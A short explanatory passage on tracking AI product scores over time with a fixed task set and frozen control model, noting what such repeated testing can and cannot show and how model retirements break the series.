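Repeating a sound set of tasks over a long period can show when a product's score changed, or that any change was smaller than a stated limit. With a frozen control model and fixed settings, it can also rule out many faults in the test. It can't show that the weights changed, because new safety rules or faulty servers can lower the same score. When a provider retires the snapshot, the series for that model ends. The tester can continue with the new model, but can tell how much of the next change in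 score comes from the switch only by running both models for several weeks before the old one disappears.
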